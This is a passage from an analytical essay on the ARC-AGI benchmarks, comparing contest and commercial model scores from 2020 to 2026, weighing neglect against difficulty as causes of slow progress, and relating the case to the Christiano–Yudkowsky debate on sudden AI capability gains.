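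### The 2024 winner on harder puzzles

In March 2025 the organisers released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the coloured grids and the two attempts. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* lists the main changes: the organisers removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, set the difficulty by testing puzzles on people, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it.

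Programs that had done well on the old puzzles solved almost none of the new ones. *ARC-AGI-2*, the organisers' paper on the new set, gives their scores on the semi-private puzzles of both versions.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| icecuber, winner in 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| the ARChitects, winners in 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3 as released, medium setting | 53% | 3.0% |

The new semi-private set has 120 puzzles, so the ARChitects' score of 2.5% amounts to three puzzles. Their program's lead over icecuber's fell from 39 percentage points on the old puzzles to about one on the new ones.

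Some of the fall was inevitable, since a program can get either rule wrong in a two-rule puzzle. But if a program gets any single rule right 56% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should solve 31% of puzzles with two rules and 18% of puzzles with three. A puzzle would need more than six rules for the score to fall to 2.5%. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that the program could not handle combined rules at all, or that the rules themselves had become harder.

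So the 2024 competition closed much of the gap on one set of puzzles but very little of the gap in the ability those puzzles were meant to measure. Specialised effort alone does not explain this, because the released o3, which OpenAI had not built for ARC, had just as large a drop in score from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. Scores fell less sharply for small networks trained from scratch on ARC data. The one behind the best paper of 2025 scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 17% on ARC-AGI-2 for its model.

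The ARChitects' method also remained more useful than their program, because other people could retrain it on new data, as the winners of the next competition did.

### The same contest again, on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize 2025 ran from 26 March to 3 November and nearly repeated the 2024 experiment. The prize money was similar, the Grand Prize still required a score of 85%, and about as many teams took part.

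| | ARC Prize 2024 | ARC Prize 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Length | 5 months | A little over 7 months |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 |
| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 |
| Awards paid for scores and papers | $137,500 | $137,500 |
| Best existing program at the start | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| Best private-set score at the end | 55.5% | 24.0% |

Scores rose by almost the same amount in the two contests, 21.2 and 21.5 percentage points. The match is a coincidence, and the odds of solving a puzzle are a fairer measure. They rose 2.4-fold during the 2024 contest and about twelvefold in 2025. The 2025 figure depends heavily on how many puzzles the ARChitects' program solved at the start, which was three. The increase would have been nineteenfold if the program had solved two and ninefold if it had solved four, but either would still be well above the 2024 increase.

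The 24% is also more reliable than the 55.5%, because contestants could no longer tune their programs to the private puzzles. During the contest they saw only their scores on the semi-private puzzles, and the organisers kept the private set for the end.

The five winning teams included three from the year before:

| Place | Team | Private-set score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2 | the ARChitects | 16.53% |
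| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% |

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company Nvidia formed the team NVARC. They started from the ARChitects' published 2024 program, kept its test-time training, and added a great deal of synthetic training data. Large reasoning models could not finish within Kaggle's time limit, according to Nvidia, so the team used them beforehand to produce practice puzzles. It then submitted a small model with 4 billion weights that had trained on those puzzles.

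The ARChitects replaced most of their old design, which wrote out each grid as a line of text. The new one used a masked diffusion model, which starts with the cells hidden, can fill them in any order, and can revise its answer. It also kept track of each cell's row and column. MindsAI developed its 2023 method further and this time published its code.

Prize money and participation stayed level from 2024 to 2025, but the 2025 contestants could also copy the best published program and use newer open models. On puzzles this hard, the top score was still 61 points short of the Grand Prize, and once again only two or three teams were far ahead of the field.

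### Commercial models on the same puzzles

In May 2025 the best commercial models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, no better than the ARChitects' old program. By December, when NVARC's win became public, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. NVIDIA wrote at the time that its small model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones, which was true of many models but no longer of the best.

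| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best commercial models | About 3% | – | Semi-private |
| November 2025 | NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 | Private |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% | $0.81 | Semi-private |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.20 | Semi-private |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | About $31 | Semi-private |
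| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% | About $14 | Semi-private |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's own figure | 95% | – | – |

The commercial scores come from the semi-private set and the contest score from the private set. Each set has 120 puzzles, and the organisers tried to make them equally difficult, so a difference of a few points between scores on the two sets means little. Most of the differences in this table are much larger.

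The difference in computing power is a bigger obstacle to a fair comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 cost 11 times as much per puzzle as NVARC's program, and Deep Think cost about 70 times as much. The differences in computing are probably smaller than these ratios, because commercial prices include the seller's margin while the contest figure covers only the hardware. Gemini 3 Pro on its own cost only four times as much as NVARC's program and beat it by seven points, although nobody had adapted it to the contest.

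Extra spending did raise scores. The start-up Poetiq wrote software that has Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly, much as Jeremy Berman's system did with Claude in 2024. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, this raised the score from 31% to 54% at 38 times the cost. Deep Think does something similar inside the model by reasoning for longer. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that both versions of Gemini 3 solved, the ordinary version used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000.

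The best commercial score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. Contest scores rose from 2.5% to 24% in a little over seven months. On the log-odds scale, the commercial models improved by about 0.58 a month and the contestants by about 0.35. The companies had far more computing power and staff than the contestants, and nobody had offered them a prize.

In January 2026 the organisers wrote that reaching 85% on this kind of puzzle was by then mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching it cheaply still needed new ideas. The next contest tested both claims.

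### ARC Prize 2026

ARC Prize raised the total prize money to $2 million for 2026 and divided it between ARC-AGI-2, a new set called ARC-AGI-3, and research papers. Entries opened on 25 March and closed on 2 November. The organisers kept the ban on internet access and the 2025 rule on publishing code.

The 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest offered $700,000 in prizes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* exists in two versions that divide this sum differently, but both reserve at least $500,000 for the best entries regardless of score, and the rest for the first to reach 85%. In 2024, contestants could count on only about $125,000 if nobody reached the threshold. A team that doubted it could reach 85% therefore had much more prize money to compete for in 2026. In the earlier version, ARC Prize also announced that ARC-AGI-2 would not return to Kaggle after that year.

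One entry from partway through the contest is an example of how small teams used the published code. Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the demonstration pairs. Alone, it scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. It took less than five minutes to run on all 240 hidden puzzles, so they used the remaining time to run NVARC's 2025 program as well. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Some of the rise from 24% may be due to the different test sets, because the running leaderboard used the semi-private set and the 24% came from the private one.

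The final scores were much higher. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the results that the organisers announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, a researcher working with the non-profit Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, came first among 3,543 teams with 91.25%. Three other teams passed 85%, and ARC Prize awarded its Grand Prize for the first time. Chen won $442,500 in total, including the prize for second place in the ARC-AGI-3 contest.

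A score of 91.25% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 2.6 points. OpenAI's 95% from September is higher, but the scores come from separate tests and the difference could be due to chance. A contest entry without internet access had effectively caught up with the best commercial models on these puzzles, roughly nine months after Deep Think came within half a point of 85%.

This also counts against the organisers' view in January that low-cost solutions still needed new science. Chen's system had to run within the contest's limits, which are meant to keep solutions cheap. But it may contain a new idea; the press release gives little detail about how it works beyond its use of open-source AI.

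The prize probably contributed less to the rise from 24% to 91% than the size of the gain suggests. The money that contestants could count on had roughly quadrupled since 2024, and there were almost two and a half times as many teams as in 2025. Contestants could also start from every winning program of the previous year. But they had much better open models to download too, which companies and laboratories had released for reasons unrelated to ARC. Four teams passed 85% in the same season, after nobody had passed 25% in the one before, most likely because all of them could use these better models. The prize then gave people a reason to fit the models into Kaggle's limits and publish how they did it, and without it there might be no open program at this level.

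### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level is scored by dividing the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the AI needed. The result is squared and capped at 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, so a low score can mean either that the AI failed levels or that it used many more actions than a person to finish them.

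The best model scored about 0.5% in the spring. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Those figures come from the organisers' standard test setup. Astra scored 99.9% with another setup that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, so scores from the two setups can't be compared directly.

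The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% took less than six months, while the prize contest for the same games was still open. The contest's results can't explain the rise, because Astra is a commercial model and could not enter.

Early tests on ARC-AGI-3 also showed how narrow specialised work can be. Using software that people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The ARChitects' score fell in a similar way between the two puzzle sets, though not to zero.

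### Did the laboratories aim at ARC?

The AI companies' scores also measure focused effort, without prize money, if the companies worked specifically on ARC; otherwise they measure the general progress of AI. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its head of research, Mark Chen, described ARC as a benchmark that the company had been targeting for a long time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then added that the company had done no special work on it and that the result came from the general model. The two remarks are compatible if OpenAI tracked its ARC score closely without building anything for the test. But OpenAI included 300 ARC puzzles in the model's training, so it did at least a little work specific to the test.

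The incentive to do well grew after that, as a good score became useful advertising. During 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all began to report ARC scores in the documents that accompany their new models.

While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found a sign that the model was already familiar with the puzzles. The organisers send each grid as rows of digits and don't mention ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. Its training data must have included a fair amount of ARC material for it to recognise the format from the digits alone.

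This does not show that Google trained the model for the test, because ARC puzzles and discussions of them are all over the public internet, and a model trained on web text will absorb some of them. The organisers wrote that they could not tell whether the exposure was intentional. They believed it was helping models solve ARC, but did not know by how much. They think the hidden puzzles may resemble the public ones closely enough to give an advantage to a model with wide experience of the public ones. They are not worried about models memorising the hidden puzzles' answers, since those puzzles are unpublished.

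*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's effort to understand GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, which had puzzled the company. The standard test setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI reran the games with the reasoning kept and older material summarised instead of cut off, the score rose from the official 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet accepted such settings as fair because OpenAI had not made them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. The gain came from fixing a weakness in how the organisers ran the model, rather than from training it on the games.

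General progress in AI probably explains most of the rise in commercial models' scores. OpenAI said it did not train the released o3 on ARC puzzles, yet that model scored ten times as high as GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning models also improved greatly in 2025 at subjects where ARC puzzles are no help. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem in a leading university programming contest. This explanation is less well supported for ARC-AGI-2, where the largest gains came after all four companies had begun to advertise their scores.

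## Did scores stall before 2024 from neglect or from difficulty?

Both neglect and difficulty held scores down. Programs like those from 2020 could have scored about 40% if people had kept working on them, so neglect seems to explain the stall below that level. Nobody came near 85% until OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, which suggests that scores that high were hard to reach. The cause is less clear between those two levels, because some methods that later scored in that range relied on ideas and hardware that researchers had for years without applying them to ARC.

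### What the 2020 programs solved between them

Melanie Mitchell reports in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the two best methods of 2020, run together, scored 31%. The record when the 2024 prize launched was 34.3%, about three points higher.

Between them, the 2020 teams solved 49% of the private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues note that all of these solutions came from some form of brute-force program search. (In September 2024 ARC Prize had said "over 50%" on the basis of the same contest, a difference of perhaps two tasks.)

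The pooled score of the programs already written in 2020 is 14.7 points above the record at launch. The 2024 contest raised the record by 21.2 points, so about 70% of that gain was within what those programs could solve between them. Only the last 6.5 points went beyond the pooled score.

This sum compares total scores without considering which puzzles were solved. The 49% from 2020 and MindsAI's 55.5% could overlap on anywhere from 4.5% (49 + 55.5 − 100) to 49% of the puzzles. The true overlap is unknown, but Chollet and colleagues write that program search and direct prediction solve significantly different puzzles. MindsAI may therefore have gained many of its points on puzzles that no 2020 program solved, while failing others that some of those programs did solve. The totals are still relevant to the question of neglect because they bear on how high a score people could have reached with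 the older methods.

### Why 49% is an upper limit

A pooled score counts a task as solved if any of the 913 teams solved it. Someone who ran all the teams' programs on a new puzzle would get many different answers and would have to choose two or three to submit without knowing which program was right for that puzzle.

A program that fails on any demonstration pair is wrong, so the pairs help narrow the choice. But with about three pairs per puzzle, several wrong programs may fit them all. If the remaining programs give ten different answers and there is no reason to prefer any of them, two guesses include the right one only 20% of the time.

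Pooling also counts puzzles that teams solved by luck. If each of 900 teams had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a certain hard puzzle right by accident, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%. The real effect was smaller, because many teams had built nearly the same library of operations and so made the same mistakes. Some entrants also wrote code for kinds of task that they guessed might be in the hidden set. Each correct guess counts towards the 49%, although the code would be of little use on fresh puzzles. Running hundreds of programs within one entry's time limit would also have been a problem.

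Later systems give a rough idea of how much of the gain from pooling several solvers' correct answers remains when a program has to choose which answers to submit. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the developer mvakde, reports that one run of a small network solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks and that several runs solved 55% between them, a gain of 11 points. Cognizant, an IT services company, combined eight networks into one system that had to choose its own answers, and its score rose only from about 76% to about 80%. The comparison is loose because the networks differ and there is less room for improvement above 76%.

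### A brute-force program at 40%

Agnis Liukis (alijs) scored 40% in 2024, the highest score Chollet and colleagues have seen from a single brute-force entry. This is better evidence of neglect than the pooled 49%, because one program reached it within the contest's limits and selected its own answers. It is almost double icecuber's 20.6% and covers about two-thirds of the distance between that score and the pooled one.

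Liukis had some advantages over the 2020 entrants. Chollet and colleagues credit much of the progress between the two contests to better libraries of grid operations, notably Michael Hodel's. Newcomers could also study several years of other people's code, and programs may have had more time to run. The 40% may be a few points too high, because Liukis received scores on the private tasks throughout the contest. The organisers have published no semi-private result to check it against.

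None of these advantages required a new idea or a better AI model. If a few skilled programmers had kept working on ARC after 2020, they could probably have reached 40%, or close to it, well before 2024. That would have been higher than the record MindsAI's neural network had set by the time the prize launched.

### Small networks trained from scratch

After the 2024 contest, several researchers got respectable ARC scores from small neural networks trained only on ARC puzzles, without a language model. This is some evidence of neglect, since someone might have built such networks earlier.

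*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which won the organisers' award for the best paper of 2025, presents the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The networks of mvakde and Cognizant are transformers, like most language models, but much smaller. All four scores below come from the public evaluation set.

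| Network | Weights | Training data | Hardware and time | Approximate cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Only the puzzle it is solving | 20 minutes per puzzle on one gaming card | – | 20% |
| TRM | 7 million, plus puzzle vectors | Public ARC tasks, ConceptARC | 3 days on four H100 processors | $670 | 44.6% |
| mvakde's transformer | – (8 layers) | Public ARC tasks, ConceptARC | 1.5 hours on one RTX 5090 | $0.67 | 44% |
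| Cognizant's transformer (September 2026) | 75 million | ARC-related tasks | Just over 4 hours on one H100 | $10 | About 76% |

The costs for TRM and Cognizant are estimates. mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* says an earlier network that cost about $2 was 333 times cheaper to train than TRM. This implies a cost of about $670 for TRM, or $2.30 per hour on one H100. At that rate, four hours cost about $10.

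TRM improves an answer in rounds. It stores the puzzle's input *x*, its current answer *y* and a block of working notes *z*, all as lists of numbers. A network with only two layers updates the notes six times using all three, then updates the answer from *y* and *z*. It repeats this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds, and during training it receives a correction after every round. *Less is More* reports a score of 21% for a network with 27 million weights that predicts the answer directly.

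TRM's input does not include a puzzle's demonstration pairs when it answers the puzzle. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that networks of this type learn from the pairs during training, when they see the demonstration pairs of each evaluation puzzle in about 1,000 altered versions. Each version has its own identifying vector, which the network adjusts during training and can use to store the rule. mvakde points out that these vectors bring the total to more than 300 million trained numbers, so only the core of TRM is tiny.

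CompressARC rests on the principle of minimum description length: the shortest description that reproduces the known grids has probably captured the rule behind them. The program adjusts a small network, and the random numbers that go into it, to minimise

*L* = KL(*N*(*μ*, *Σ*) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)) + cross-entropy

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information about the puzzle the network's input must carry. The second measures how much extra information is needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. The missing output adds nothing to either term, so the network fills it in with whatever its short description of the puzzle implies. After 2,000 adjustments, the program submits the result.

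Liao and Gu built their network so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle changes the answer in the same way. This design matters a great deal, because a standard image network called a U-Net, also restricted to one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the tasks.

The two transformers also depend on how they represent a puzzle. mvakde gives each cell three coordinates, for its row, its column and the grid it belongs to. Replacing these with a single coordinate along a line lowered the score from 44% to 24%. Removing the vector that identifies each puzzle had the same effect. Cognizant uses similar coordinates and trains its network to predict four cells ahead, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%.

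### Could anyone have built them in 2020?

The size of these networks would not have prevented researchers from training them before 2024. The smallest version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had 124 million weights (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*), more than Cognizant's network has. The earlier network by mvakde, which has 28 million weights and scored 27.5%, trained in two hours on a single A100, a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

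CompressARC is the easiest of the four to imagine someone building in 2020. It needs no dataset, and its main components (a variational autoencoder, a network that respects symmetries, and a standard training algorithm) were all in the literature by 2016. In 2021, *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* applied the same principle, minimum description length, to the puzzles, though with hand-designed descriptions of grids instead of a neural network. CompressARC would have been a remarkable result in 2020, but it would not have raised the record, because icecuber's program scored 39% on the public evaluation set that year, almost twice CompressARC's 20%.

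The other three depend more on later work. TRM and mvakde's network were trained on ConceptARC, which was released in 2023, and mvakde's newer code can also use ARC-AGI-2 tasks. mvakde expected the score to drop without ConceptARC but had not tested this. The three-coordinate scheme builds on a 2021 method of encoding position, although a team in 2020 could have marked rows and columns another way. Several other refinements mainly save time. A good team that knew the recipe could probably have built a network in 2020 that scored between 30% and 45% on the public tasks, but it is much less certain that the team could have reached 76%.

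Public scores also overstate how well these systems perform. TRM simplifies an earlier network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), whose developers claimed 41% on public tasks. HRM scored 32% when the organisers ran it on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The score of icecuber's program fell about twice as much between the public and private sets.

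Such drops have two likely causes. One is accidental overfitting to the public tasks, which is how Chollet explained the gap in earlier results, according to a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. The other is that the private tasks were slightly harder, and ARC Prize had evidence of this in September 2024.

If the other networks lost nine points on hidden tasks, as HRM did, TRM and mvakde's network would score about 35%, level with the record when the prize launched in June 2024, and Cognizant's would score about 67%. The joint system of the MIT and Cornell groups lost 15 points in 2024, and a loss that large would leave Cognizant's network at about 61%. TRM may lose less, since ARC Prize got 40% when it retrained the network from the published code. On these estimates, only Cognizant's network would clearly have beaten the June 2024 record.

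Kaggle's limits on computing would have been a further barrier. CompressARC would need about 33 hours for 100 puzzles, but each entry was allowed only 12. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes TRM's training on ARC-AGI-2 as far beyond what the contest allowed. The paper's own network did most of its training before the contest, spending 48 hours on public tasks with four H100s. It then needed only a little more training on the hidden puzzles, where it scored 6.67%, close to the original TRM's 7.8% on public ones.

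The most serious objection to the hindsight argument is that nobody in 2020 knew which choices would work. No deep-learning entry in the 2020 contest scored above 1%, according to Chollet and colleagues. A researcher who tried an ordinary network and solved almost nothing had no sign that better coordinates and a vector for each puzzle would help so much. Even in 2026, people found these methods partly by luck. Cognizant built its network to support an evolutionary search. The search disappointed, and Cognizant then noticed that the network was the better result.

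mvakde did not expect a plain transformer to reach 45% either, and wrote afterwards, "I don't understand why others didn't figure this out." The post suggests that researchers underestimated deep learning, found experiments too expensive to run properly, or had their attention on large language models. The first and last of these are forms of neglect. The cost of experiments was a real constraint in 2020, when each trial would have taken far longer than it does on a modern graphics card.

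### The case for difficulty

Hundreds of teams worked on ARC in 2020, and none of them passed 20.6%. By June 2024, two more contests and several generations of language models had raised the best score by less than 14 points. Nobody then won the $600,000 Grand Prize, and the best entry fell 29.5 points short. If a good solution had been easy to find, somebody should have found it.

The failure of so many teams in 2020 is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because nearly all of them tried brute-force search. Their nine hundred attempts tested that approach thoroughly but left others largely unexplored. Teams in 2024 tried a wider range of approaches, so their failure to reach 85% is stronger evidence that the puzzles are hard.

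The two leaderboards of 2024 ended with nearly the same top score despite very different computing budgets, which surprised ARC Prize. This suggests that limited computing power, one possible result of neglect, was not the main obstacle at scores of about 55%.

By contrast, as far as Mitchell could tell in the summer of 2024, MindsAI rose from 34% to 43% largely by using more computing to generate and train on more examples. She was relying on interviews, since the team had not published its method. The two observations are compatible if extra computing helps a good method until the method nears its limit.

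One promising idea required better models. Chollet suggested in 2019 that neural networks could guide a search for programs, and he described the approach in detail in a talk in November 2020. But according to Chollet and colleagues, language models could not write such programs until 2023. More effort in 2021 could hardly have produced the results that Ryan Greenblatt and Jeremy Berman got from newer models in 2024, so difficulty caused this part of the delay.

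### The organisers' explanation and its critics

Chollet and colleagues attribute the stall to a lack of progress in AI as a whole. In their view, researchers spent 2020 to early 2024 building larger models that memorised more but were hardly better at handling unfamiliar problems. A conventional model stops learning when its training ends, so it can only relate a new puzzle to examples it has already seen, and ARC puzzles are meant to differ from all of them.

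Later results have supported this account of what was missing. Test-time training, which raised the record in 2024, lets a model keep learning from the new puzzle. The small networks take this further, and *ARC Prize 2025* notes that all their training that matters for a particular task takes place at test time.

The larger claim, that low ARC scores reflected a lack of general intelligence in AI, is harder to defend. Liukis reached 40% with brute-force search, which involves very little intelligence. Chollet and colleagues accept this point and conclude from the pooled 49% that a large part of the test gives no useful information about progress towards AGI. The record could therefore have risen from 34% to nearly 50% without any such progress, so its failure to rise during those years is poor evidence that AI research had stalled.

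For a related reason, Mitchell doubts that solving ARC is necessarily the way to AGI. She compares search-heavy solutions to chess computers, which search vast numbers of moves where good human players rely on abstraction. The small networks support her view. Cognizant's network can only do ARC puzzles, yet it solves about three-quarters of the public ones.

mvakde accuses the organisers of a bias against deep learning. According to the post, they credited the success of HRM and TRM to repeated processing because they assumed that an ordinary network could not solve ARC, although a plain transformer does as well as TRM. mvakde is promoting a rival network, but the organisers' own tests, as summarised in *Less is More*, partly support the criticism. HRM's two-level recursion raised its score only from 35.7% to 39.0%. Correcting the answer over several rounds, by contrast, doubled the score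 from 19% to 39%.

### Did the unclaimed prize show that no solution existed?

In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues wrote that ARC had survived five months of intense scrutiny with so much money on offer, and that this was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist." The report describes the situation on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.5% on the semi-private set. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman recalls that his record had lasted two weeks. The revised report of 9 January 2025 still contained the claim that the solution did not yet exist.

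The mistake lies in how much an unclaimed prize can prove. By Bayes' rule, the odds that no solution exists should rise by the factor

P(no winner | no solution) / P(no winner | a solution exists)

The top of this fraction is 1, because nobody can win without a solution. The bottom depends on who had the solution. If it was a program that could run on Kaggle, contestants might have had an even chance of finding it in five months. The fraction is then 1 / 0.5, and the unclaimed prize doubles the odds that no such program existed. If the solution belonged to a company whose model could not enter, the prize would have gone unclaimed anyway, so the fraction is 1 and the unclaimed prize is not evidence either way.

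OpenAI was in that second position. It had almost certainly started work on o3 before entries closed on 10 November, and the contest's rules excluded it. The scrutiny was also less intense than the organisers implied, because only a few teams had competitive programs three months into the contest.

The organisers may have meant a solution that was open and cheap enough to run within the contest's limits, and o3 was neither. The claim looks reasonable on that reading, since even in September 2026 Cognizant's eight networks together reached only about 80% on the easier public tasks. But the failure to find a cheap, open solution in five months is evidence about cost and published methods, and much weaker evidence that the field lacked the ideas to solve ARC at all.

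### Dividing the gap

Neglect could mean that too few people worked on the ARC puzzles, which money and publicity can correct. It could also mean that plenty of researchers worked on them, but nobody tried a suitable method that already existed. In that case, more contestants may not help much if they all copy the approach that won last time.

Test-time training is an example of a neglected idea. Yu Sun and colleagues used it in a 2020 paper, cited by Liao and Gu, to help networks handle unfamiliar data. MindsAI first applied it to ARC in 2023 and took the top score in 2024 with a model that Chollet and colleagues place in Salesforce's T5 series. The idea was therefore available for about three years before anyone applied it to ARC, and suitable small models were available for at least part of that time.

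The record at launch was 50.7 points below the Grand Prize threshold. The table splits this gap into ranges according to what later showed that each was achievable. It assumes that Cognizant's network would score 65% on hidden tasks, about 11 points below its score on public tasks.

| Range | Points | Who or what reached it | Likely explanation for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.3% to 40% | 5.7 | Liukis, by brute-force search | Neglect of the benchmark |
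| 40% to 49% | 9.0 | All 2020 entries pooled | Partly neglect of the benchmark, partly the difficulty of choosing answers |
| 49% to 55.5% | 6.5 | MindsAI, by test-time training | Neglect of the right idea |
| 55.5% to 65% | 9.5 | Cognizant's small network | Partly neglect of the right idea, partly difficulty |
| 65% to 85% | 20.0 | o3 | Difficulty |

If the two mixed ranges are split evenly, difficulty accounts for about 29 points of the gap (roughly three-fifths), neglect of the right idea for about 11 (a fifth), and neglect of the benchmark for about 10 (a fifth). The even split is a guess. Difficulty's share falls to about two-fifths if both ranges are counted as neglect and rises to about three-quarters if both are counted as difficulty.

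The 2024 contest closed 21.2 points of the gap. The same even split assigns about 17 of those points to the two kinds of neglect and 4 or 5 to difficulty. Difficulty explains most of the 29.5 points that remained.

These shares are for June 2024. In 2020, neither ConceptARC nor the language model that MindsAI later used existed, and no model could write useful programs. Some of what counted as neglect by 2024 was therefore difficulty in 2020. The range below 40% is the exception, because brute-force search was already winning the contest in 2020.

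## What does the case say about how fast focused effort can close a gap in AI ability?

Forecasters of AI progress want to know whether an ability that lags today could catch up within months. If it lags because few people have worked on it, one well-funded team might close the gap before employers, regulators or safety researchers had time to react. If it lags because it is hard to develop, its slow past progress is a better guide to the future. The ARC case gives some support to both expectations. Neglect explains perhaps two-fifths of the gap that remained in June 2024, and the prize probably caused a little over half of that year's rise in scores.

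### The argument about neglect and sudden progress

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend), expects important AI abilities to improve fairly smoothly. In a 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote and debate, he argues that people make steady progress on whatever they are trying to improve, while features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". He does not treat the large jump in usefulness from chimpanzees to humans as a precedent for AI, because evolution never selected apes for usefulness.

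Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that a small advance in method can greatly improve results. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he argued contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but broke the trend in Go performance.

Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) returned to the dispute over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. By one estimate, its closest rival would have needed four times as many frames. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano's view. Christiano answered that the likelihood of such a jump depends on how fast earlier progress was, how many people worked on the earlier and new projects, and how directly those projects aimed at the measure in question.

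He thought few people had tried to get AI to learn Atari games from so little play. Combining two published methods would already have beaten the record, suggesting it was easy to beat. If DeepMind had made a similar effort and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10 to 20% chance of big progress.

Christiano also holds that valuable goals attract many people. He expects anything close to transformative AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021, so he expects large surprises only in things that matter less. In Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he applies the same reasoning to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, arguing that few people worked on flight because an aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered. Yudkowsky answers that the line of research leading to general AI might be one that few people have pursued for a couple of years,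 because societies often neglect research frontiers.

ARC supports the claim that scores on neglected benchmarks can rise quickly, though it had not been entirely neglected. More than 900 teams had tried the puzzles in 2020, nearly all with the same approach. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* recounts a remark by Chollet that large laboratories had also tried them and had not shared their results because they were bad. Unpublished failures hide past effort, so a forecaster who judges neglect by counting papers will expect quick success too often.

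The contest cannot show whether valuable abilities already attract too much research for sudden progress, because solving ARC puzzles has no commercial value. OpenAI's o3 is more relevant because it came from language model research, by then one of the most crowded fields in technology. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI's models took four years to go from 0% to 5%, and then reports 75.7% for o3. However, o3's ARC score was largely a by-product of the broader work on language models.

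Christiano and Yudkowsky can each cite this result in support of their views. Christiano expects abrupt change in abilities that improve as by-products of other work. But the result also shows that a crowded field can still surprise people on an ability that few of its researchers are targeting, which is close to what worries Yudkowsky.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's clearest bet was on mathematics. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. AI systems reached it in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one, the ratio of the two probabilities. A single event is only modest evidence, but many well-funded teams were working on mathematics, so earlier neglect cannot explain the fast progress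 there.

### Was the 2024 rise a jump?

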